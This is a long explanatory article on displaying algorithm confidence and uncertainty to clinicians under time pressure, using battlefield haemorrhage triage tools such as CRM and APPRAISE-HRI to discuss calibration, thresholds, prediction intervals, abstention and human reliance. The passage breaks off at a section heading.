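# Displaying algorithm confidence and uncertainty to clinicians making time-critical decisions

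## What a confidence display is and what it is meant to do

Clinical prediction tools are programs that use a patient's measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to estimate what is wrong or what will happen next. A confidence display is anything such a tool shows on its screen, beside or instead of a bare answer, to help the clinician judge how far to rely on it. It can be a percentage, a colour, a cautious word or a notice that the tool has no answer.

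A medic has three casualties from one explosion and seconds to choose which two go on the helicopter. One has a tourniquet on his thigh and is screaming. Another is unconscious. The third is sitting up, pale, and insists that he is fine, and his heart rate and blood pressure are close to normal. A sensor on his finger feeds a tablet, which shows an amber bar and the number 60.

The tablet resembles a real one. Li (2026), in *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Hemorrhagic Shock for Injured Warfighters*, describes compensatory reserve measurement (CRM), a score that a neural network computes from the pulse waveform. It runs from 100%, when the body can still fully offset blood loss, down to 0%, when it no longer can and the patient is in shock. The bar is green down to 75%, amber from 75% to 40%, and red below 40%. The gauge is meant to show decline that heart rate and blood pressure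 can miss. In one set of screenshots, the score falls from 90 to 60 to 20 while both hardly change.

### Three quantities behind one amber light

The 60% on this gauge is a severity index. It describes how ill the casualty is now, and 60% means that his body has used up a good part of its reserve. A predicted probability is the algorithm's estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 60% chance that he is bleeding severely. A confidence score is the algorithm's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. For example, an algorithm might class him as "not bleeding" with a confidence score of 60%, which is only slightly better than chance. A high value also means something different on each measure. A high reserve is good news, a high probability of shock is bad news, and a high confidence score is neither until the medic knows which answer it belongs to.

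Some tools show more than one of these. *Real Time Battlefield Casualty Care Decision Support* (Nemeth, Amos-Binks and colleagues, 2022) describes 4TDS, a prototype phone system that shows a low, medium or high risk of internal haemorrhage on one screen and a probability of shock on another. The haemorrhage model was APPRAISE-HRI, a US Army algorithm that has since become a separate phone app, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in April 2024. According to the clearance summary, republished by the medical-device software firm Innolitics, the app's middle level (level II, "Average") means that haemorrhage is about as likely as in the trauma population generally. In the validation study, patients with haemorrhage were 0.70 times as likely as other trauma patients to receive this result, so it changes a medic's estimate only a little. It does not mean that the patient is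 moderately ill or that the algorithm's answer is uncertain.

For a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its answer follows from the probability it gives the event, which makes the two easier to confuse. If a model puts the probability of bleeding at *p* and answers with the likelier outcome, its implied confidence in that answer is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Probabilities of 95% and 5% both give 95% confidence, but in opposite answers, and confidence is lowest, at 50%, when the probability of bleeding is also 50%. This assumes good calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the event happens. An amber light in the middle of a risk scale therefore also marks the cases where the answer is least dependable. But a display that used green for high confidence would show green for a patient who is almost certainly bleeding.

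People tend to associate red, yellow and green with danger, even when the colours are meant to show confidence. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments in which 923 members of the public used a wind forecast to decide whether to cut the power in an area at risk of fire. In two of the experiments, red, yellow and green marks showed the forecasters' confidence. A legend explained this, but participants still rated the colours a far more natural sign of danger than text, blur or transparency. The colours did no obvious harm in that task, since decisions shifted in much the same way as with text labels. The result makes the same confusion plausible among clinicians, but the experiments tested only laypeople with cents at stake.

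### The forms a display can take

For a casualty who may be bleeding internally, a designer can choose among at least nine forms:

| Form | What the medic might see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "Probability of severe bleeding: 40%" |
| Natural frequency | "4 in 10 casualties with these readings are bleeding severely" |
| Range | "Systolic pressure in 30 minutes: 70 to 95" |
| Colour band | An amber bar for any score from 40 to 75 |
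| Words | "Severe bleeding possible" |
| Prediction set | "Cause of shock: bleeding or collapsed lung" |
| Abstention | "No prediction: too few similar cases" |
| Signal-quality warning | "Weak finger signal: check sensor" |
| Explanation | "Main factors: rising heart rate, falling systolic pressure" |

A single screen can combine several forms of confidence display. *The impact of the Trauma Triage App on pre-hospital trauma triage* (2020), a trial protocol, describes an app in which ambulance crews answer six questions, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The app then calculates the probability of severe injury and advises for or against a higher-level trauma centre, based on a preset threshold. The crew sees the probability as well as the advice, so they can tell a patient just over the threshold from one far over it, which they couldn't do from the advice alone.

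A range gives more information than a single number but is harder to interpret. If the range is a prediction interval, it should contain the true value with a stated frequency, often 95%. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, found that even outside emergencies, nurses and shift planners often misread 95% intervals around staffing forecasts, and that the intervals lowered their confidence in their decisions. A prediction set lists possible answers instead of giving numbers. It is built to contain the true answer with a stated frequency, and a longer list indicates more uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2026), a review of models that read signals such as heart tracings, cites evidence that prediction sets have improved diagnostic accuracy more than showing only the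 most likely diagnosis and its probability.

Withholding an answer is the most drastic of the nine. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) sketches an adviser for clinicians that suppresses any recommendation below 6 on a ten-point confidence scale, on the grounds that clinicians must check every suggestion and a confident wrong one wastes their effort or misleads them. However, Karraz and Shahin (2026) hypothesize in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance, whatever the system's rate of missed cases. They have not tested this idea. If they are right, a blank screen is dangerous because it could mean low risk, low confidence or a sensor that has fallen off. This is a good reason to use the term abstention only when a tool withholds a prediction and shows that it has done so.

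An explanation gives the reasons for an output, which users can easily mistake for evidence that the output is reliable. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive-care prototype, shown to 14 doctors and nurses, that lists the three factors that weighed most in a prediction of deterioration. For one patient, the prediction was correct, but two standard methods of producing the list disagreed, and only one ranked first the vital sign that had set off the alarm. A wrong prediction can also come with a plausible list. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, reports experiments in which some styles of explanation led users to infer more certainty than the system warranted.

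### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose the model puts the pale man's probability of severe bleeding at 50%. Of ten men with his heart rate and blood pressure, five may have a torn spleen and five may not, and more records of those two measurements would not tell the groups apart. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The model's training data may also include few or no cases like his. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The CRM algorithm, for instance, was trained on measurements from healthy volunteers, taken while a laboratory device drew blood away from their upper bodies. A casualty who is burned and very cold as well as bleeding differs greatly from those volunteers.

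*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* (2026) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty in one model of allergy risk. People with mid-range levels of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, have an estimated probability of 0.443 because that group is a mixture of allergic and non-allergic people. The estimate for people with low IgE and a markedly raised eosinophil count is much less certain because it rests on only 36 participants. A single label can hide both kinds of uncertainty, and the model labels probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 alike as "intermediate".

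The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If similar patients have had different outcomes, the medic can trust the 50% and plan for both possibilities, sending the man if there is room and checking him again soon if there is not. If the model has seen too few cases like his, the 50% is itself doubtful, and a second examination is more useful than the displayed number. Most clinical systems, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), combine both kinds of uncertainty into one confidence score, so the clinician cannot tell which response fits.

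### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Reliance is what a person does with advice. Since advice can be right or wrong, and a clinician can follow or reject it, there are four outcomes:

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is the habit of accepting automated outputs without enough checking, whereas over-reliance is an outcome in a particular case. A medic who never checks the algorithm's output will appear to make no mistakes as long as the algorithm is right.

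A confidence display should help clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. It can do that only if what it shows differs between the two. A warning under every output makes people more sceptical of all advice, which probably reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. A study that counts only one of these errors can therefore make a useless display look successful.

There is a further complication, which is that "followed" includes cases where the clinician would have done the same thing anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that needs the person's answer from before the advice arrived. It yields two rates:

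- **Relative AI-reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Küper and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%) but switched to right advice in only 139 of 1,384 (about 10%). They mostly kept their own answer whatever the algorithm's output, so they look good if judged on over-reliance alone. A display that made them even warier of the algorithm would have done harm.

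### Why reported trust is a poor stand-in

Trust is what people feel or report, and it is much easier to collect than behaviour. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 57 studies measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only six measured trust in relation to whether the system was right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain why trust and reliance can differ. Trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance happens case by case. Somebody can distrust a tool but depend on it because they have nothing better, or trust it because it usually agrees with them. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted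 half of them. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they had noticed something was wrong, but it would not have shown how often they accepted the recommendations anyway.

In an acute care survey reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 75% of 57 clinicians said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, against 44% for the critically ill. The lower trust could be healthy wariness where the stakes are highest, but it could equally lead clinicians to reject good advice, or disappear on a busy night. The survey percentages don't show which of these would happen in practice.

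### A medic is not a radiologist at a desk

Most research on clinicians working with AI concerns diagnosis, including image reading. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 were on diagnosis and 20 were on screening and triage. A radiologist works from an image that doesn't change, and can reopen it, ask a colleague, and often learn later from surgery or pathology whether the reading was right.

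The medic's case keeps changing, and APPRAISE-HRI produces a new output every minute. Recognition, evacuation and surgery must all fit within the median survival time from haemorrhage, which the U.S. Army's *Vital Signs* puts at only two to three hours. The readings are also worse, because a finger sensor on a cold or shaking hand gives a poor signal. *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023), the paper that introduced the Army's algorithm, describes a first step that discards unreliable vital signs before scoring. That should improve the score, but the medic cannot see how much data was left unless the screen also shows a signal-quality warning. The users are different too, and may be tired, distracted, inexperienced or overwhelmed by the number of casualties, according to Service to America Medals' *Jaques Reifman and the APPRAISE Team*, a profile of the developers. A medic who hands a casualty over to a helicopter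 crew may never find out whether that person was bleeding, so experience does little to correct misplaced reliance on the algorithm.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single type of study covers all of this. A calculation can set an upper limit on the information a display could give a medic, given how common severe bleeding is among the casualties, but it does not account for how people behave. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a display format because researchers assign the format at random and know which outputs are wrong. However, the participants are rarely experts. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

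Trials with clinicians test expert users, but usually on prepared cases with no patient waiting. Experiments with time limits or lost sleep add one pressure at a time, which helps identify causes but poorly imitates a night with several casualties. Studies with medics test the right users but have relied heavily on their opinions. In the tests of 4TDS, for example, 47 medics rated their agreement with a statement that they were confident in their decisions with its haemorrhage display, and the average was 5.6 out of 7. All of them also assessed the simulated casualties correctly, which is encouraging but doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong output.

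Studies of systems in daily use can measure patient outcomes, which matter most. However, the display is introduced along with an algorithm, new training and often a new protocol, so it is hard to attribute any change to the display itself. Regulators' files contain narrower evidence. For the class of device that includes APPRAISE-HRI, the FDA requires a usability assessment showing that the maker has addressed the risk of users misinterpreting the status indicator. A medic in such an assessment could correctly read "level III" as high risk every time and still follow the indicator when it is wrong.

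## What a probability, a colour or a range can tell a medic

Arithmetic alone can show how far a reading should move a medic's estimate, and when it should change the decision.

### Calibration

Suppose the tablet puts the pale man's probability of severe bleeding at 40%. That number is well calibrated if about 40 of every 100 casualties given it are bleeding severely. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) ranks tests of calibration by strictness. The easiest compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, so a model can pass by predicting that rate for everyone. A harder test compares predicted and observed frequencies at each level of risk. The hardest requires the right risk for every combination of inputs, which the paper calls utopian.

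A model that is well calibrated in one group of patients can mislead in another. The table shows what happens when a hypothetical model, perfectly calibrated where 10% of trauma patients are bleeding, is used where 30% are.

| Stated probability | Observed where 10% are bleeding | Observed where 30% are bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 in 100 | 17 in 100 |
| 10% | 10 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| 20% | 20 in 100 | 49 in 100 |
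| 50% | 50 in 100 | 79 in 100 |

The calculation assumes that the two places differ only in the proportion of patients who are bleeding. Bleeding patients have the same range of readings in both places, and so do patients who aren't bleeding. The model still ranks patients as well as it did before, but patients given a 10% probability of bleeding now have a 30% probability.

Models that rank patients well can still be poorly calibrated in practice. Van Calster and colleagues cite a check of two heart-disease models on two million British patients. Both ranked people about equally well, but one overstated their risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off for treatment, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

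The base rate alone does not predict which way a model will err. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that overstated the risk in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease, compared with 31% of the patients used to build the model. The higher rate alone would lead one to expect the model to understate the risk. Patients also differ between hospitals in their risk factors and how ill they are, and staff may measure things differently. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that such differences are normal even between centres that select patients by similar criteria.

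Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting prolonged postoperative ICU length of stay* (2026) reports the calibration slope of a model for heart-bypass patients. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out correctly, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. The slope was 0.97 on held-out patients from the original database and 0.63 on 5,972 patients from another database. At a slope of 0.63, a stated probability of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 80%, if there is no other calibration error.

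For trauma, *Development and validation of a pre-hospital “Red Flag” alert* tested a model that predicts the risk of severe haemorrhage on 2,999 new patients. Predicted and observed risks agreed adequately, except among patients with a predicted risk of 40% to 50%, a group that would include the pale man at 40%. Of the patients in that group, 32% had severe haemorrhage.

### The same three levels in two populations

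APPRAISE-HRI combines heart rate and the two blood-pressure readings in a linear regression model and sorts the result into level I (low), II (average) or III (high), without giving a probability. To convert a level to a probability, a medic needs the base rate (the share of comparable casualties who are bleeding) and the likelihood ratio (how many times as common the level is in bleeding patients as in others).

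The sum works in odds. A 30% probability is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43.

- Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio
- Probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The FDA summary for APPRAISE-HRI gives the counts from its validation on 5,895 trauma patients, of whom 543 had haemorrhage. The prior odds of haemorrhage were therefore 543 to 5,352, or 0.101. APPRAISE-HRI assigned Level III to 48% of the patients with haemorrhage and 7% of the others, a ratio of 6.88. Multiplying 0.101 by 6.88 gives odds of 0.70 for a Level III patient, which is a probability of 41%. The last column below repeats the calculation for a group in which 30% have haemorrhage, as might happen after a large explosion.

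| Level | Patients with haemorrhage | Likelihood ratio | Probability at 9.2% base rate | Probability at 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, "low" | 25 of 1,372 | 0.18 | 1.8% | 7% |
| II, "average" | 257 of 3,888 | 0.70 | 6.6% | 23% |
| III, "high" | 261 of 635 | 6.88 | 41% | 75% |

After the explosion, a "low" casualty is slightly more likely to be bleeding than an "average" patient was in the validation study, but the level I ratio is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.26 gives the "low" casualty a 5% to 10% chance of bleeding. A medic who has learned that "low" means about 2% would underestimate the risk even at the bottom of that range.

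In the population from which the labels were derived, most level III patients (374 of 635) did not have haemorrhage. Often, most patients given a high-risk label do not have the predicted event. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of in-hospital mortality in neurocritical care* (2026), nearly 70% of the patients classed as high risk for death survived to discharge. Of the 543 patients with haemorrhage, 282 were at level I or II, so a unit that evacuated only level III casualties would leave behind more than half of those who were bleeding.

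All this assumes the ratios stay the same across populations, and the evidence for that is decent but incomplete. *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (Defense Health Agency, 2025) reports that the validation data came from nine American sites and that an independent statistician ran the analysis. But the ratios differed from those in the development study, where *APPRAISE-HRI* found 0.28, 1.00 and 5.75 among 1,659 patients. With the development figures, a "low" casualty in the 30% group has an 11% probability of bleeding instead of 7%.

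The FDA summary reports consistent results across ages, sites and types of injury, except that the algorithm was less consistent at identifying haemorrhage in patients with penetrating injuries, mainly because the study had few of them. This gap matters a great deal to an army medic because bullets and fragments cause penetrating injuries.

A medic could also misuse the ratios by counting the same evidence twice. The ratios describe the first output for each patient, but the app produces a new one every minute. Two level III results in a row come from much the same heart rate and blood pressure, so applying the ratio of 6.88 twice would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A medic who raises the starting estimate because the man's pulse is fast, and then applies the ratio, also counts the pulse twice. The starting estimate should come from other facts, such as how close he was to the blast.

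### When a probability should change the decision

Whether 7% or 23% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do. If a false alarm does harm *F*, a miss does harm *M* and the probability of bleeding is *p*, the average harm from acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because acting is a mistake only if the casualty is not bleeding. The average harm from waiting is *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when *p* is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

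If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the medic should act when the probability of bleeding is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. In the validation population, level II meant 6.6%, so the medic should wait and check again. In the group where 30% of casualties are bleeding, the same level means 23%, so the medic should act. With this threshold, level II justifies action when the base rate is above about 14%, and level I when it is above about 38%. Level III justifies action even if fewer than 2% of casualties are bleeding.

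*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to suspected ovarian cancer. It scores each outcome by the percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, and 5 for unneeded surgery. Treatment does not save everybody, so a miss adds 80 points of harm (95 − 15). The threshold is then 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or 6%, which picks up 98% of cancers. Counting total errors treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation. The cut-off that minimised that count was 31%, and it picked up only 88% of cancers.

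How much harm each kind of error does also depends on the situation. Wynants and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm where specialist care has long waiting lists, because they delay patients who need treatment. In the extreme case of a full helicopter, if sending the wrong man means leaving a bleeding one on the ground, a false alarm may be about as bad as a miss, and the threshold rises towards 50%. In the 30% group, only level III passes 50%.

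With three casualties and two seats, the medic needs to rank the casualties, and the levels are too coarse to do that reliably. Two-thirds of the patients in the validation study were at level II, so ties would be common. A well-calibrated probability would break many of them.

Whether a calibration error matters also depends on the threshold. If a medic acts at 10% or above, a stated 45% that should be 32% doesn't change the decision, but a stated 8% that should be 20% does, although the two errors are about the same size.

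### What a colour band hides

Risk bands treat everyone in the same band as alike and separate people on either side of a border, however close their risks are. For this reason, Wynants and colleagues prefer continuous risks for most decisions. They make an exception for emergency medicine, where clinicians have little time to deliberate and groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier. How much useful information this grouping loses depends on how precise the underlying number is.

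CRM has borders at 75 and 40. The number between them has a definite meaning in the laboratory, where researchers increase the suction on a volunteer's lower body until the volunteer nearly faints. Bedolla, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Comparison of Machine Learning-Enabled Devices for Measuring Compensatory Reserve Status*, give the formula that defines the true value:

- Reserve = 1 − (current suction ÷ suction at which this person's circulation fails)

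Someone who will fail at 70 mmHg has a true reserve of 43% at 40 mmHg. The device has to estimate this reserve from the pulse waveform alone, without being given the pressure at which the person will fail.

If the screen shows 42 and the error is up to 10 points either way, the bar is amber and the true value lies between 32 and 52. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 40% chance that the casualty belongs in red. A reading of 74 is also shown as amber, while a reading of 39 is shown as red, although it is only 3 points lower than 42. With an error of up to 10 points, the true value is certain to be amber only for readings from 50 to 65, and with an error of up to 20 points, it is not certain for any reading.

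The error is probably larger than ten points. Gonzalez, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Wearable Photoplethysmography-Based Sensor for Compensatory Reserve Measurement Monitoring*, compared the algorithm's output with the true value in 20 volunteers. With a hospital finger sensor, the median error was between 18 and 24 points, depending on how they filtered the signal. Bedolla and colleagues compared CRM with the older Compensatory Reserve Index, also in 20 volunteers. The two typically differed by 5 points, but about 1 in 20 pairs of readings differed by more than 20. The smaller typical difference doesn't prove that either algorithm is accurate, because both learned from the same kind of experiment to predict the same quantity and can make the same errors.

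Bedolla and colleagues conclude that a single reading should not drive a triage decision and that the trend is more informative. This makes arithmetical sense, because a constant error cancels out when the medic looks at the change. A fall from 62 to 42 is worrying even if both numbers are 10 points too low. CRM met the paper's criterion, a fall of at least 15 points within five minutes, on average about 20 minutes before the experiment had to stop. But a medic who has just arrived has no trend yet, and the amber bar looks the same with or without one.

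### How to build a range

A display could convey uncertainty honestly by showing "32 to 52" instead of 42, but somebody has to work out how wide the range should be. Split conformal prediction can do this for any model. For example, the makers of a model that forecasts systolic blood pressure 30 minutes ahead could use it to produce intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

1. They set aside 99 past patients whose later pressure they know and whom they did not use to train the model.
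2. They run the model on each patient and record the size of the error.
3. They sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 12 mmHg.
4. For each new casualty, the screen shows the forecast plus and minus 12, so that 85 becomes "73 to 97".

If the new casualty comes from the same population as the 99, his error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors, and even for a poor model, though its intervals will be wide. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the new casualty could swap places with any of the earlier patients without changing the statistics. That requirement fails if the earlier patients came from a city emergency department and the new casualties are burned or freezing soldiers.

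Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all casualties. If 85 of every 100 casualties are stable and the intervals contain the true value for 95% of them, coverage among the 15 who are bleeding can be as low as 62% and the overall figure will still be 90%. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026), which applies the method to ambulance travel times, notes that the basic version gives every trip the same margin, however uncertain that trip is. It also considers two refinements. In one, the model predicts a low and a high value for each trip and the method adjusts both, so that harder trips get wider ranges. The other calculates a separate margin for each priority class. A separate margin for unstable casualties would help similarly, but only if the makers had enough data on such casualties to calibrate it.

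Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, explain how a clinician can use an interval when treatment depends on a value passing a limit. If the whole interval lies beyond the limit, the clinician can treat with confidence. If it straddles the limit, the clinician may want to measure again or use a better instrument. They also warn that an interval labelled 95% makes the clinician overconfident if it contains the true value only 80% of the time.

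That rule suits a clinic better than a triage point. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the medic should act once the chance that the pressure will fall below the limit reaches 10%. A 95% interval that spans the limit could have 5% of the probability below the limit or 50%, and its two ends do not show which. For a simple send-or-wait decision, the probability of crossing the limit is therefore more useful to the medic than the range.

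### How to build a list of possible answers

Prediction sets are built the same way, with diagnoses in place of blood pressures. The model gives each possible diagnosis a probability. For each of the 99 set-aside patients, the makers record how far the probability of the true diagnosis fell short of 100%. If the 90th smallest shortfall is 80 points, the screen lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For a casualty with probabilities of 55% for bleeding, 30% for a collapsed lung and 15% for a heart injury, it would show "bleeding or collapsed lung". Under the same assumption as before, such lists include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average.

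For a yes-or-no question, this guarantee can mean very little, because a set containing both answers is always right. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) achieved close to 90% coverage, but 72.7% of its sets contained both answers. All the errors must therefore be among the 27.3% that gave a single answer. If coverage was exactly 90%, those single answers were right only about 63% of the time. Someone who saw "90% guaranteed" beside a single answer would greatly overestimate its accuracy. The paper recommends reporting the accuracy of single answers alongside coverage.

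A list can also be hard to act on. There is a best action when probabilities are calibrated and the harm from each mistake is known, whereas *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not settle how best to use a prediction set. "Bleeding or collapsed lung" could mean 75% and 25% or the reverse, and the medic may be able to treat only one at first. The list does rule out the diagnoses it omits, which may help when there are many candidates.

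The guarantee covers only the outcome used for calibration. APPRAISE-HRI's developers, for example, counted a haemorrhage only if the patient had both a documented bleeding injury and a transfusion. A prediction set calibrated on that definition would carry no guarantee about bleeding in a patient who received no blood. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in road crashes, notes the same limit for unrecorded injuries and for new regions without labelled data.

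### How to build an abstention

To let a tool abstain, its makers need a confidence score that separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones, and a cut-off below which the tool gives no answer. They can test the model on held-out patients and raise the cut-off until the remaining predictions are right often enough. A higher cut-off makes the answers more accurate but leaves more patients without an answer. Both the accuracy and the share of patients without an answer can change when the tool is used on a new population, as can any calibration.

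A triage tool would do better to abstain when it cannot establish whether a casualty's probability of bleeding is above or below the medic's threshold for action. If it abstains when it has low confidence in the more likely outcome, it will give no answer for casualties whose probability of bleeding is around 50%, though a medic whose threshold is 10% has good reason to send them. That medic's hard decisions are near 10%, where the tool would report 90% confidence that the casualty is not bleeding.

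A model can still make a prediction when data are missing. Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression*, describe one that predicts clotting failure after injury. It fills gaps with prior probabilities and updates its prediction as results arrive. In a limited test, it ranked a patient with clotting failure above one without it 77% of the time within seconds of arrival, 84% within three minutes and 87% within 6 to 15 minutes, once blood-gas results were in. Chance would give 50%. A display that showed which inputs were still missing would let the team judge whether to wait another ten minutes for them, which is often too long for a patient who may be bleeding to death.

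### Confident answers to unfamiliar cases

A confidence score can be high for the patients least like those in the training data. A simple classifier adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and the further the total is from the dividing line, the closer the probability gets to 0% or 100%. This calculation doesn't measure how closely the patient resembles those in the training data. If almost all the training patients with slow pulses were not bleeding, a very slow pulse produces a confident "not bleeding". But the casualty may be bleeding and so cold that his heart has slowed, which the model cannot detect without an input for temperature. A separate check on how far the inputs lie from the training data can catch some of these cases, but not those where pulse and blood pressure look ordinary.

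The tests by Gonzalez and colleagues contain a neat example with sensors. They ran CRM on signals from a hospital finger sensor and from a soft patch on the back of the upper arm. With one common filter, the patch did better on both of the usual checks and much worse on the answer that mattered:

| | Finger sensor | Arm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-quality score (maximum 1) | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Median heart-rate error, beats per minute | 2.7 | 1.5 |
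| Median CRM error, percentage points | 18 | 31 |

The quality score measured how closely the pulses resembled one another, not how closely they resembled the waveforms in CRM's training data. Gonzalez and colleagues think that difference in shape is the likely cause of the errors. A green "good signal" light based on the score would have reassured a medic about readings that were typically wrong by 31 points.

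Bad signals are also a problem. Bedolla and colleagues acknowledge that CRM cannot yet recognise movement artefacts and other noise, which were rare in the laboratory. The algorithm also stretches each five-second piece of signal to the same height before analysing it, so it treats a faint pulse from a cold finger as the same size as a strong one and produces a number for both.

Other designs do report doubts about the measurements along with the result. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* describes an algorithm that reports a triage colour and a separate rating of its reliability. An abnormality in the measurement of one vital sign lowers the rating, and good measurements of the others cannot raise it again. This is cautious, and it separates the severity of the injury from the reliability of the sensor. It would still rate the arm patch as reliable, because the patch's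 measurements looked fine.

### When confidence can improve the team

Suppose an algorithm is right in 80% of cases. It marks 70% of cases as confident and is right in 95% of those. Out of every 100 cases, it therefore gets 66.5 of the 70 confident ones right, but only 13.5 of the other 30, or 45%. If a clinician accepts the confident answers and decides the other cases alone, overall accuracy depends on how well the clinician does on cases where the algorithm is often wrong.

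| Algorithm right when confident | Clinician right on the rest | Team right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 45% | 80% |
| 80% (the mark carries no information) | 70% | 77% |

In the bottom row, the algorithm is right in 80% of cases whether or not it reports high confidence, so handing 30% of them to a clinician who is right 70% of the time makes the team less accurate than the algorithm alone. Miscalibration in a new population has a similar effect. If accuracy on the "confident" cases falls from 95% to 85% and the clinician is right in 70% of the rest, the team is right in only 80.5% of cases overall.

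Assuming 70% on the hard cases is also optimistic. Where vital signs cannot separate bleeding patients from the rest, a medic who looks only at vital signs will do no better than the algorithm. The medic's advantage comes from signs the algorithm lacks, such as pallor, confusion or a small hole in the back. Checking for these takes a minute or two per casualty. The confidence mark can show which casualties to check, but it adds little if the medic has no time to check them.

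Accuracy is a crude target for triage. In the APPRAISE-HRI validation population, a tool that labelled every patient "not bleeding" would have been right 91% of the time and missed all 543 haemorrhages. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a team that is right in 81.5% of cases can easily do better than one that is right in 87.5%, if its mistakes are to send people who did not need to go.

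## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

In the last section's team example, a confidence score helps only if people accept the confident answers and do better than the algorithm on the rest. Researchers have tested whether members of the public do either, mostly by recruiting participants from websites that pay for short online tasks. These participants cost little to recruit, so researchers can change one feature of a display and keep everything else the same.

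### A score that changed reliance but not accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 individuals, participants saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, and gave an answer. They could then keep their answer or take the model's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half of the participants also saw a confidence score, expressed as the number of times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

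With the model's confidence score displayed, participants accepted its answer much more often when confidence was above 80%, whereas without the score they accepted it about equally often at every confidence level. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to hand over the question before seeing the model's answer. But displaying the score did not make final answers more accurate.

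On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the same cases were hard for both. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own answers were no better than the model's. For the pair to be more accurate than the model alone, people must have knowledge that the model lacks, and that knowledge must help in the cases where the model is weak.

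Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants information that the model lacked. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told half of the participants that they had this extra information. This made no significant difference, but the test was weak because including marital status improved the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, from 83% to 84% on held-out data.

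### Percentages and frequencies

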